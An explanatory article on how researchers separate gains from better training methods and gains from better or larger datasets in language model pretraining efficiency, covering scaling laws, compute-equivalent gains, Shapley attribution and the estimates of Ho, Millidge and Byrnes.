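# Separating algorithmic improvements from data quality and quantity gains in language model progress

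## How efficiency gains are measured and where data enters

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers by making these predictions one after another. A model gets most of its abilities in pretraining, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal settings step by step to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. Pretraining takes a lot of computing, but each year developers need less of it to reach the same level of performance. Researchers usually call this decline algorithmic progress.

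The term "algorithmic progress" suggests better methods, such as new model designs or training procedures, but the training text has changed over the same years. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, take as typical of 2019 a public dataset of about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. Their 2025 example uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from scrapes of the whole web. Part of what is called algorithmic progress therefore comes from data, and researchers dispute how large that part is. Its size matters for forecasts because most public datasets are selected from the same web crawl, and developers can improve a selection from a fixed stock only so far. A neutral term that covers both sources is software progress, which Anson Ho, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, defines as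 a reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data.

### Tokens, loss and compute

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a program called a tokenizer. The tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues started with 16.2 billion words of web text, which their tokenizer turned into 22.9 billion tokens. The text a model trains on is its corpus. The model itself consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of tokens. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

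Loss is the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. It is the average, over every token in a test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one in twenty, the loss is ln 20, or about 3.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 20, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. Lower is better for both. Because a model can partly memorize its training corpus, researchers normally compute the loss on text held out of training. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens. Losses are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way, since a long token is harder to predict than a short one.

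Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction costs about 2N operations. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND shortcut is accurate. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. Their large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

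This formula does not depend on what the tokens are. A line from a textbook takes as much compute to process as a line of advertising, and a sentence takes as much on its tenth appearance as on its first. Any benefit from better text therefore appears as better performance at the same compute, just as the benefit from a better method does.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training. Researchers train many small models, record their losses and fit a curve, which spares them from finding the best configuration by trial at full size. The form in widest use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

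L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is never wholly predictable. For example, several words could reasonably follow "she put the keys on the". The term A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, since N parameters cannot fully capture the language even after perfect training. The term B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, since the model sees only a sample of the language and takes a limited number of learning steps. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Both penalties shrink with diminishing returns as N and D grow. At the fitted β of 0.28, doubling the tokens reduces B/D^β by about 18 percent.

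Two conditions on the formula matter when the corpus changes. First, E depends on the text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists published values from 1.68 to 2.01 for models trained on various web corpora. A model can thus show a lower loss merely because the test text is easier. Second, D counts fresh tokens, each seen once. Good text is often too scarce for that, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, and developers then train for several epochs, or full passes over the same corpus. One remedy is to replace D with effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would be worth as much as the tokens actually used. Each further epoch adds less effective data than the one before, and the total approaches a ceiling.

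A fixed compute budget can be used to train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. For each budget, some combination of model size N and token count D gives the lowest loss. Plotting that loss against compute gives one falling curve for each way of training, and researchers measure efficiency gains by comparing these curves.

### The compute-equivalent gain

A drop in loss from 3.00 to 2.84 is hard to interpret by itself, and hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit. Their method starts with two models trained with the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without. It then estimates the compute C′ that training without the improvement would need to match the improved model. The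 compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Both models should be the best possible for their compute, since almost any change looks large beside a badly tuned baseline.

Some invented numbers show the reading. Two setups, old and new, produce these losses on the same held-out text:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old setup | Loss, new setup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 2.84 |
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 2.92 | – |
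| 4 × 10²⁰ | 2.84 | 2.67 |
| 8 × 10²⁰ | 2.77 | – |
| 24 × 10²⁰ | 2.67 | – |

The new setup reaches a loss of 2.84 at 10²⁰ FLOP. The old setup needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4. On a graph of loss against compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the horizontal distance from the new point to the old curve represents the gain. In this example, a reduction in loss of about 5 percent is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. Researchers also describe the new run as having an "effective compute" of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is its actual compute multiplied by the gain.

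The two curves in the table are not parallel, so no single number describes the improvement at every budget. At 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP the new setup reaches a loss of 2.67, for which the old one needs 24 × 10²⁰, so the gain has grown from 4 to 6. Gundlach and colleagues account for this scale-dependent gain by defining it as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The function has no value where the old curve flattens out above the loss that the new setup reaches, because no amount of compute would bring the old setup down to that loss.

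### One shift, several causes

Suppose the runs at 10²⁰ FLOP in the table trained a 700-million-parameter model on 24 billion tokens (6 × 0.7 billion × 24 billion is about 10²⁰). Suppose too that the old corpus held only 750 million distinct tokens, each used 32 times, and that this was as effective as training on 10 billion fresh tokens. The old loss might then break down as 1.80 for E, 0.50 for the limited model size and 0.70 for the limited data. With β at 0.3, raising effective data from 10 to 24 billion tokens shrinks the data term from 0.70 to 0.54, and the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.84.

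Several changes would do this. A better optimizer, the procedure that turns prediction errors into parameter changes, might extract 2.4 times as much from each pass over the same text. A cleaner corpus of the same size, with coherent prose in place of advertising and garbled pages, might make each token as useful as 2.4 of the old ones. Or the developer might collect 24 billion distinct tokens of the old sort and train on each once. N, D, compute and both losses are the same in all three cases, so the gain is 4 in each. The horizontal shift therefore measures the size of an improvement but doesn't identify its source. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) state this limitation for their own estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*.

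The causes have different effects at other budgets. If the effective data in the old corpus can never exceed 12 billion tokens, the data term cannot fall below about 0.66, and the loss stays above 2.46 however large the model. Fresh text removes that lower bound on the loss. A better optimizer might raise the 12-billion-token limit or might only help the model reach it sooner. Distinguishing these cases requires training more models and changing one thing at a time.

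Separating method gains from data gains requires distinguishing data quantity, data quality and the model recipe. Data quantity is the number of distinct tokens available, not the number processed, which also counts repeats. Data quality is how much the model learns per token of the corpus. The model recipe is everything in training apart from the data. Patel and Han list architecture, optimizer, parameter initialization, learning rate schedule and other settings. A method gain is a compute-equivalent gain from a better recipe with the corpus held fixed, and a data gain is one from a better or larger corpus with the recipe held fixed.

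Data quantity and quality can enter the scaling law separately. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) describe quality by a number Q between 0 and 1 and write the last term as B/(D^β Q^γ). Clean, representative text has Q = 1, and by their simplest measure a corpus with a tenth of its tokens corrupted has Q = 0.9. The formula is based on the idea that poor data acts like less data. For example, in a standard problem of sorting items into two classes, if a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, 100 examples carry about as much information as 64 clean ones. Their experiments support the formula for noise they injected. It is less clear whether a single number can describe the quality of web text, which has many kinds of flaws, including dullness as well as corruption.

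In practice, data quality and quantity also compete. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, did better on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) when trained on the 20 percent of web text that a quality classifier rated highest than on a random sample, and better still with the top 5 percent. But keeping only the top 5 percent leaves a twentieth of the distinct tokens, so a long enough training run must repeat them many times.

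### Dividing the credit when improvements overlap

Measuring a method gain and a data gain separately is not enough to determine how much each contributed to the progress between two dates, because the gains may overlap. Suppose a better corpus filter alone gives an eightfold gain and a better optimizer alone gives a fourfold gain, but together they give a 16-fold gain instead of the 32-fold gain expected from multiplying them. This could happen if the new optimizer handles noisy text better and the filter has already removed most of the noise.

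This kind of overlap occurs in real measurements. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes between an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and a modern transformer, the design behind current language models. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, while a direct comparison of the two complete models gave 7.9.

In the invented case, it is easier to count gains in doublings of compute, because multiplying gains then becomes adding doublings. The filter alone gives a gain of 3 doublings, the optimizer alone 2, and both together 4.

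| Order of adoption | Credit to the filter | Credit to the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Filter first | 3 | 1 |
| Optimizer first | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The optimizer gets half the credit if it comes first and a quarter if it comes second, even though the optimizer itself is the same. The last row is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint product among its contributors. It gives each factor its average added contribution over all possible orders, and the shares always sum to the whole. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the rule to image classifiers, averaging over the six possible orders of three factors (compute, data and the year, which stood for the state of algorithms).

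The rule is fair in a precise sense, but it is still a convention. It splits the overlap equally, here taking half a doubling off each side, and no experiment could show that this split is the true one. The shares also depend on the unit. Erdil and Besiroglu divided points of accuracy, and dividing doublings of compute could give different shares for the same history. In practice, the calculation is also difficult because it requires results for all four cases: neither improvement, each one alone, and both. The historical record mostly contains old methods on old text and new methods on new text, so the mixed cases have to be estimated with a statistical model, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, or measured in new training runs.

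### What the estimates disagree about

Researchers who agree on these definitions can still divide the gain very differently, depending on what they count as algorithmic, what they measure performance on, and at what scale.

The word "algorithmic" is used broadly for every reduction in training compute, including reductions from better text, and narrowly for gains from methods alone. Some items are hard to classify under either use. Changing the ratio of tokens to parameters alters how much text a model needs, but not the text itself or the architecture. Text written by another model is data, but the 6ND estimate of training compute leaves out the compute used to produce it. Similar headline figures can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published estimates in which costs halve every 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that their agreement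 means little because two concern the efficiency of training and the other the efficiency of running a finished model.

Loss on held-out text is a smooth measure of performance and needs no test questions. Kaplan and colleagues found that as their models improved on text like their training corpus, they improved about equally on other kinds of text, with a roughly constant difference in loss. That finding holds for models trained on one corpus. A new corpus can change the difference, and one that resembles the test text gives a model an advantage unrelated to general ability. For comparisons across corpora, Patel and Han used benchmarks instead of loss, though the results were noisier. Developers can also aim their training at benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain equivalent to five times the compute on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as actually using five times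 the compute.

The choice of performance target makes measured efficiency gains depend on scale. An old method can reach an easy target with little compute, which makes later improvements look small, but it may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or never reach it. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that an earlier estimate for image recognition could vary about tenfold depending on the target chosen. Gains from data also depend on scale. According to the formula in *InfoLaw*, the best corpus favors quality when the training budget is small and diversity when it is large, so an experiment can correctly measure a filter's value for small models and still give the wrong figure for a large one.

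## The view that better data belongs inside algorithmic progress

One argument for counting gains from better text as "algorithmic progress" is that much of what people call better data is the output of a better program. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes software that reduced 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 15 trillion tokens. A further filter picked out 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text, and models trained on this subset, FineWeb-Edu, did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The gain came from a better procedure for choosing among existing pages. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post by Steven Byrnes, likewise argues that FineWeb-Edu "was algorithmically filtered", since nobody curated it by hand.

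On this argument, the line between corpus and model recipe depends on what counts as the start of training. If training starts from the raw crawl, the filter is an early step of the program and the optimizer a later one, and improving either gives the same result for less compute. Experimenters have a practical reason to start from the finished corpus instead, since they can hold it fixed while they change the recipe, but the filter they leave out is still an algorithm.

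Another commenter on Byrnes's post extends the argument to synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. On this view, better synthetic data comes from better algorithms, so the gain is algorithmic. The commenter's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It trained on a great many games, all generated by its own algorithm. The analogy is looser for language models, whose synthetic text often comes from a larger model that also took compute to train. The argument also doesn't cover some kinds of data, such as new material that companies pay human experts to write, which is hard to call an algorithm.

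The case for a single total is strongest in forecasting, where it does not depend on how anyone classifies a data filter. If a forecaster wants to know how much compute a given capability will require in two years, a fourfold reduction in compute from better text changes the answer as much as one from a better optimizer. Anson Ho therefore counts both as software progress in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho uses the total to ask how soon a leading laboratory could reach a given level of ability, and how soon afterwards people with much less compute could train a similar model.

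### How Ho and colleagues estimated the total

Much of the debate starts from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues. They collected published results for more than 400 language models and evaluated 25 existing models themselves. The results were perplexities on three standard test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. Their method needs each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters N and training dataset size D, which were all available for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, because results from the same paper tend to resemble each other.

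They then altered the scaling law so that parameters and data become more effective as time passes. For a model published in year Y, with Y₀ as a reference year, they defined

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀)).

With these effective quantities in place of N and D, the scaling law becomes

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀)),

where a = αα′ and b = ββ′. Each year the penalty for a finite model shrinks at rate a and the penalty for finite data at rate b, even if N and D stay the same. These two yearly rates are what the method counts as algorithmic progress.

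Ho and colleagues then fitted the formula's constants to the observed losses. They compared about 90 variants of the formula by leave-one-out cross-validation, which meant fitting a variant to all the models except one, predicting the loss of the missing model, and repeating this for every model. In their preferred variant, A and B differ between the three test texts, while the exponents and yearly rates are the same for all three. They set E to zero because they could not estimate it from their data, and found that including it hardly changed the result.

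Effective parameters grow at a rate of a/α per year and effective data at b/β. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of these rates. The first version of the paper gives a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040, so effective parameters grow at 0.06 per year and effective data at 0.90, for a total of 0.96. At that rate, effective compute doubles (equivalently, the compute needed for a given loss halves) every ln 2/0.96 years, or a little under nine months.

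### Where a better corpus enters the equations

In this formula, D is only a count of tokens. Suppose developers in 2021 train on cleaner text than developers used in 2020, with the same N and D. The loss falls, and only the yearly factors can account for the fall. If Q rises so that Q^(−γ) shrinks at rate b, the data penalty with a quality score, B/(D^β Q^γ), is identical to the data term of Ho and colleagues. With the constants above, effective data grow by a factor of e^0.90, or about 2.5, each year. The fit would look the same if training methods had not become more data-efficient and each token of new text had lowered the loss as much as 2.5 tokens of the previous year's text.

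Filtering can add even more to the time trend. A filter that discards most of a corpus lowers the dataset size D, so the scaling law predicts a higher loss. If the observed loss falls instead, the yearly factors have to account for the whole difference.

A larger corpus enters the equations differently, through D, which Ho and colleagues measured as the size of the dataset without counting repeats. In the earlier invented example, one run uses 750 million distinct tokens 32 times each and another uses 24 billion distinct tokens once. Both runs use the same compute, so the improvement is software progress by Ho's 2026 definition. Under the 2024 formula, D rises 32-fold and the improvement counts as scaling. That formula's time trend therefore covers data quality but not data quantity. Ho and colleagues also tried four versions that accounted for repeated passes. The median halving times ranged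 from 3.5 to 9.2 months, depending mainly on whether they dropped models with an unknown number of epochs or assumed a single epoch for them.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement in data quality the measured trend reflects. In reply to the comment about FineWeb-Edu, Byrnes argues that better training data only slightly lowers perplexity on a fixed text. A filter that helps a model answer science questions may do little for its predictions of a Wikipedia article. If Byrnes is right, the 2024 estimate misses much of the benefit of better data, even though its equations allow for data quality. This problem is separate from the distortions that arise when some training corpora include Wikipedia and others don't. Anyone defending a single total would then still need an estimate that includes the data gains.

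### The headline results

In the version published at NeurIPS, Ho and colleagues report that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That is a threefold reduction per year, with an interval of about 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Their preferred formula alone gives a halving time of 6.1 months and a narrower interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months, so much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of formula.

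If the eight-month trend held from 2014 to 2023, it would amount to a gain of about 22,000 times. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues treat the 22,000 figure with caution, since no pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near that large. They could attribute part of it to the transformer. Replacing earlier designs with it was worth about 9.6 times as much compute (interval 4.3 to 34.5), or 23 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Even this part may not come purely from the method, because many of the older models trained only on the small training set that came with the test, while later ones usually trained on large general corpora.

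To divide the improvement in predictions among its causes, they calculated Shapley values for pairs of models. The following are some of the published shares, in percent:

| Models compared | More parameters | More data | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 50.2 | 26.0 | 24.4 |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8 | 38.2 | 5.0 |
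| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 63.1 | 29.7 | 7.4 |

A fourth factor, better use of parameters, contributed almost exactly zero for nearly every pair of models compared, so "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" leaves it out. Overall, the paper attributes 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

The paper's conclusion calls the larger share "compute scaling", but a summary by Epoch AI more accurately attributes it to "increased compute and training data". In the comparison between the 2012 network and GPT-3, larger datasets account for 26 of the 76 points on the scaling side. The division therefore counts data quantity as scaling and data quality as algorithmic progress. Adding the two data columns would not give the total contribution of data, because "better use of data" also includes optimizers and architectures that learn more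 from the same text.

Ho's 2026 essay estimates faster software progress than the 2024 figure. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. This covers all of training, including the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho based the guess partly on later studies that used benchmarks instead of perplexity, whose central estimates include 6 and 16 times per year. Ho also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer model trained with the same amount of compute. Its higher score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, implies a gain of 2 to 5 times per year. Ho calls the evidence overall "pretty shoddy" and says the guess could change from one day to the next.

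### A comparison with image recognition

Image recognition offers a case where the training data changed much less. Erdil and Besiroglu developed the approach in 2022 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition programs. Their formula predicts a model's accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising with effective compute and the other with effective data, each with its own yearly trend. They fitted it to results from about a hundred models.

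Several important models trained on the same number of images. AlexNet, the 2012 model that Erdil and Besiroglu use as a baseline, and the later ResNet-50 both trained on the standard 1.28 million photographs. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65 percent of the improvement between the two to algorithms and 35 percent to compute. Larger training sets appear only with later models, where they account for 12 to 28 percent of the improvement. Epoch AI roughly attributes 45 percent of the overall improvement to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to more data. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

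Better photo selection cannot explain much of that pace, so better methods can evidently produce rapid progress on their own. This doesn't establish that they did so for language models, where overall progress was similarly fast but the training text was also changing.

The two studies also attribute the gains to different sources. On ImageNet, improvements that made better use of compute explained 4 to 11 times as much of the progress as improvements that made better use of data. Effective compute grew by about 101 percent a year and effective data by about 38 percent, though the interval for data ran from −47 to 134 percent, so the true figure could be zero. For language models, the fit by Ho and colleagues attributed nearly all the gain to effective data. This difference does not by itself show that language models improved because of better corpora and image models by other means.

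### Why the fit cannot locate the gain

Ho now regards the language-model split as "pretty weak evidence". Small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from data to parameters, but the combined rate changed much less.

The cross-validation results in the first version of the paper show how little the data constrain the split. Ho and colleagues tested versions of the formula that fixed one of the two yearly rates at zero. The table gives each version's lowest average squared error on models left out of the fit.

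| Progress allowed in | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Use of both parameters and data | 0.0486 |
| Use of data only | 0.0487 |
| Use of parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Neither | 0.0631 |

Leaving out progress altogether makes the predictions clearly worse, but putting it on one side rather than the other makes almost no difference. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for a and from −0.002 to 0.080 for b, so either rate could be zero. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to 1,000 random resamples of their models, a high value of one rate usually went with a low value of the other, and the sum of the two was positive in about 95 percent of the resamples.

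The cause lies in the data. Each model provides a single loss, the sum of the two penalties, and the typical N, D and publication date all rose together over the decade. The penalties also change slowly. With the fitted exponents, ten times as many parameters reduce the first penalty by only 14 percent, and ten times as much data reduces the second by 9 percent. Neither penalty becomes small enough to isolate the other, and inconsistencies in how papers measured perplexity easily obscure the differences.

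In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the 2022 paper, the ImageNet team notes in a reply that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help. Such models are rare, and training them now would only partly solve the problem, because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones at small scale. Even a precise split between parameters and data would not separate better data from better algorithms, since a cleaner corpus and a more data-efficient optimizer both enter through b.

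The instability of the split is a reason to report only the total, but unrecorded differences in data can bias the total too. The 2024 method assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good software. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens if some of that quality is unrecorded and is related to how much compute developers choose to use. The quality of a private corpus is one example. If the laboratories with the best text also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the text's effect to compute. Each doubling of compute then looks more effective than it is, so the improvement over time appears equivalent to fewer doublings, and the estimate of progress is too low. The estimate is too high if developers with small budgets have the best text. Ho accepts the criticism and notes that the true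 growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

### Whether the source of the gain can run out

Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), objects that calling all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic" gives a false impression of what drove it. A single total can also mislead forecasters because it hides whether the sources of progress can run out. Byrnes makes this point about engineering improvements that make better use of hardware, since a chip cannot run at more than 100 percent of its capacity. Filtering has a similar limit because the quality score Q cannot exceed 1, so cleaning a corpus can't produce an exponential trend indefinitely.

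The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose compute requirements fall threefold each year, with a twofold gain from better filtering and a 1.5-fold gain from better methods. Extrapolating the combined rate over ten years gives a gain of about 59,000-fold. If filtering reaches its limit after three years and methods keep improving at the same rate, the gain is about 460-fold. The historical total is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from it which one to expect.

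A defender of the total can reply that methods run out too, since the field could switch to the transformer only once. Dividing the past gain into data and methods would not show how much further gain either can provide, and a long-run trend already averages over sources that ran out and were replaced by others. Some evidence supports this reply. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed at each year from 2016 to 2020 and found no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived. The rate was faster after every cutoff, much faster for 2017 and slightly faster for the others. However, they describe the test as too weak to detect modest changes, and their data end in 2023.

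The reply is more convincing for a two-year forecast than for a ten-year one, which depends on new sources continuing to appear. Some forecasting questions require the breakdown from the start. Ho, for example, considers whether AI systems that automate AI research could speed up progress without more computing hardware. If most gains come from methods that help only in larger training runs, a shortage of compute would hold such systems back. Gains from better data might not be limited in this way, though Ho leaves open to what extent.

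## The view that most of the gain comes from data

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into two terms, compute and an "algorithmic" remainder. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge splits that remainder into algorithms and data, and argues that better data accounts for a large fraction of it, though not all. In 2026, Anson Ho and Steven Byrnes instead asked how much of the gain known changes in method could explain.

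### Millidge's argument

Millidge argues from experience in the field that developers changed their core training methods very little between 2022 and 2024 but greatly enlarged and improved their datasets. Two later changes mattered a great deal in this account: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. Both depend on having the right datasets. Millidge considers most other new methods, such as the Muon optimizer, minor by comparison.

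Millidge uses "high quality" to mean data that match the tasks people want a model to perform or, put cynically, the tests. Clean text does not necessarily qualify. A well-written page of medieval history, for example, does little for a model that will be judged on its programming.

Millidge compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam since birth will beat an equally gifted child who has never been to school, even if neither has seen the questions. Similarly, a newer model can score higher without learning any more efficiently. The older model may still be better at things nobody tests, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. The analogy explains how data could have produced the gains, but it is not evidence that it did.

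Millidge relies more on a thought experiment in which a developer trains a model as large as GPT-4 on the kind of text used for GPT-3, with enough of it to match GPT-4's dataset in size. Millidge expects that model to be substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. This prediction is a judgement, since probably nobody has trained such a model. Still, successive models grew while their data improved, so observers can easily credit scale with gains that came from data.

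Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, apparently mostly from large AI laboratories. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a news article in Transformer, reports that AI companies still spend far less on outside data than the tens of billions they spend on compute. This spending shows that developers expect more data to be worth the price. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because much of the money buys expert demonstrations and practice environments for later stages of training.

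Millidge calls the essay "theoretically just vibes" because it presents no detailed evidence, and proposes testing its claim by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 and 2025 data, with compute held fixed. Millidge would bet heavily that the datasets matter more. Patel and Han later ran a small-scale version covering 2019 to 2025 and measured a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model recipes.

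### Qwen3 and Llama 2

The essay's most specific comparison is between two openly available model families, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). Millidge describes their architectures and training setups as practically identical and attributes Qwen3's much better results almost entirely to its data.

The developers' descriptions largely support the first claim. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer with three standard refinements: RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary position embeddings. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists the same three, plus an extra normalization step that keeps training stable and a tokenizer with about 152,000 possible tokens, compared with Llama 2's 32,000. The data differ far more. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens from public sources. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion, including trillions that earlier Qwen models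 had written as textbooks, questions and answers, and code. But Millidge exaggerates the contrast by describing Llama 2's corpus as mostly random web pages, since Touvron and colleagues cleaned their data and gave extra weight to the most factual sources.

A comparison of equally large models cannot isolate the effect of better data, because 18 times as many tokens also means 18 times as much compute. Qwen3-32B scores 83.6 on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, against 62.6 for the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, but it used about 17 times the compute. The 6ND formula makes it possible to pair models that cost about the same to train:

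| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 34B | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6 | 44.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | 62.6 | 54.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 | 51.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.0 | 72.6 | 70.9 |

BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and the last column averages two sets of mathematics problems. At equal compute, Qwen3 leads by zero to four points on MMLU and by more than 35 points in mathematics. Only the MMLU scores are closely comparable, because the two teams prompted their models differently on reasoning and mathematics, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap in mathematics.

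The table probably understates the gains possible from Qwen3's data. Qwen3-4B was trained on 9,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama 2 70B and 20 for Chinchilla. Developers train small models on this much text because small models cost less to run. With the same compute, a larger model trained on fewer of the same tokens would probably have scored higher. Even so, the pattern fits Millidge's account of targeted data better than a general gain in efficiency, because the gap is widest in mathematics, where the Qwen Team used a specialized model to write training text.

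The Qwen3 results also include a substantial gain from method. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, which contain many networks but use only a few of them for each token. The Qwen Team found that these models performed about as well as ordinary ones with five times as many active parameters, trained on the same data. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, so the method gives a roughly fivefold gain in compute efficiency, at least for models trained on so many tokens. Millidge's "practically identical" is therefore true only of Qwen3's ordinary models.

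### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

Ho reaches a similar view by elimination in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, almost six years after GPT-2. If software progress cuts the compute needed tenfold each year, which is Ho's best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two models don't look very different as algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and uses newer forms of attention, but Ho finds it hard to see how such changes could add up to a factor of a million.

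The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes further changes, several of which would not reduce the number of operations. Training with 8-bit numbers, for example, makes each operation faster. The model's latent attention compresses what it must keep in memory about earlier text, which mainly helps with long passages. Multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several tokens ahead, could improve learning itself, but nobody has suggested that it raises efficiency by a factor of thousands.

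Ho therefore considers it plausible that most of the gain came from better data, and finds Millidge's case most persuasive on synthetic data and distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). Both can greatly reduce the compute used for the final model, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used for the larger one. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than methods that help only in larger runs.

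But Ho is "not yet totally convinced that the numbers add up". Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found extremely fast progress. For better data to explain that progress, filtering and better mixtures of ordinary text would have to supply very large gains. Ho also suggests that a few methods became more valuable as training runs grew, and expects both these methods and better data to have played an important part.

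The elimination argument also depends on the tenfold annual rate, which Ho considers tentative. In 2024, Ho and colleagues' central estimate was threefold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 730 over six years. Methods could explain a much larger share of that total, leaving less to attribute to data.

### How much the known methods explain

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, tries to add up the gains from individual methods directly. Excluding the transformer and the later correction of its ratio of tokens to parameters, Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have cut training compute by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. In this estimate, mixtures of experts account for perhaps a threefold reduction, five smaller changes together for less than 1.5-fold, and innovations that nobody has measured properly for another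 twofold. Byrnes treats data separately and gives no general figure for its effect, but is almost certain that it improves the best models, since companies would not otherwise pay so much for it.

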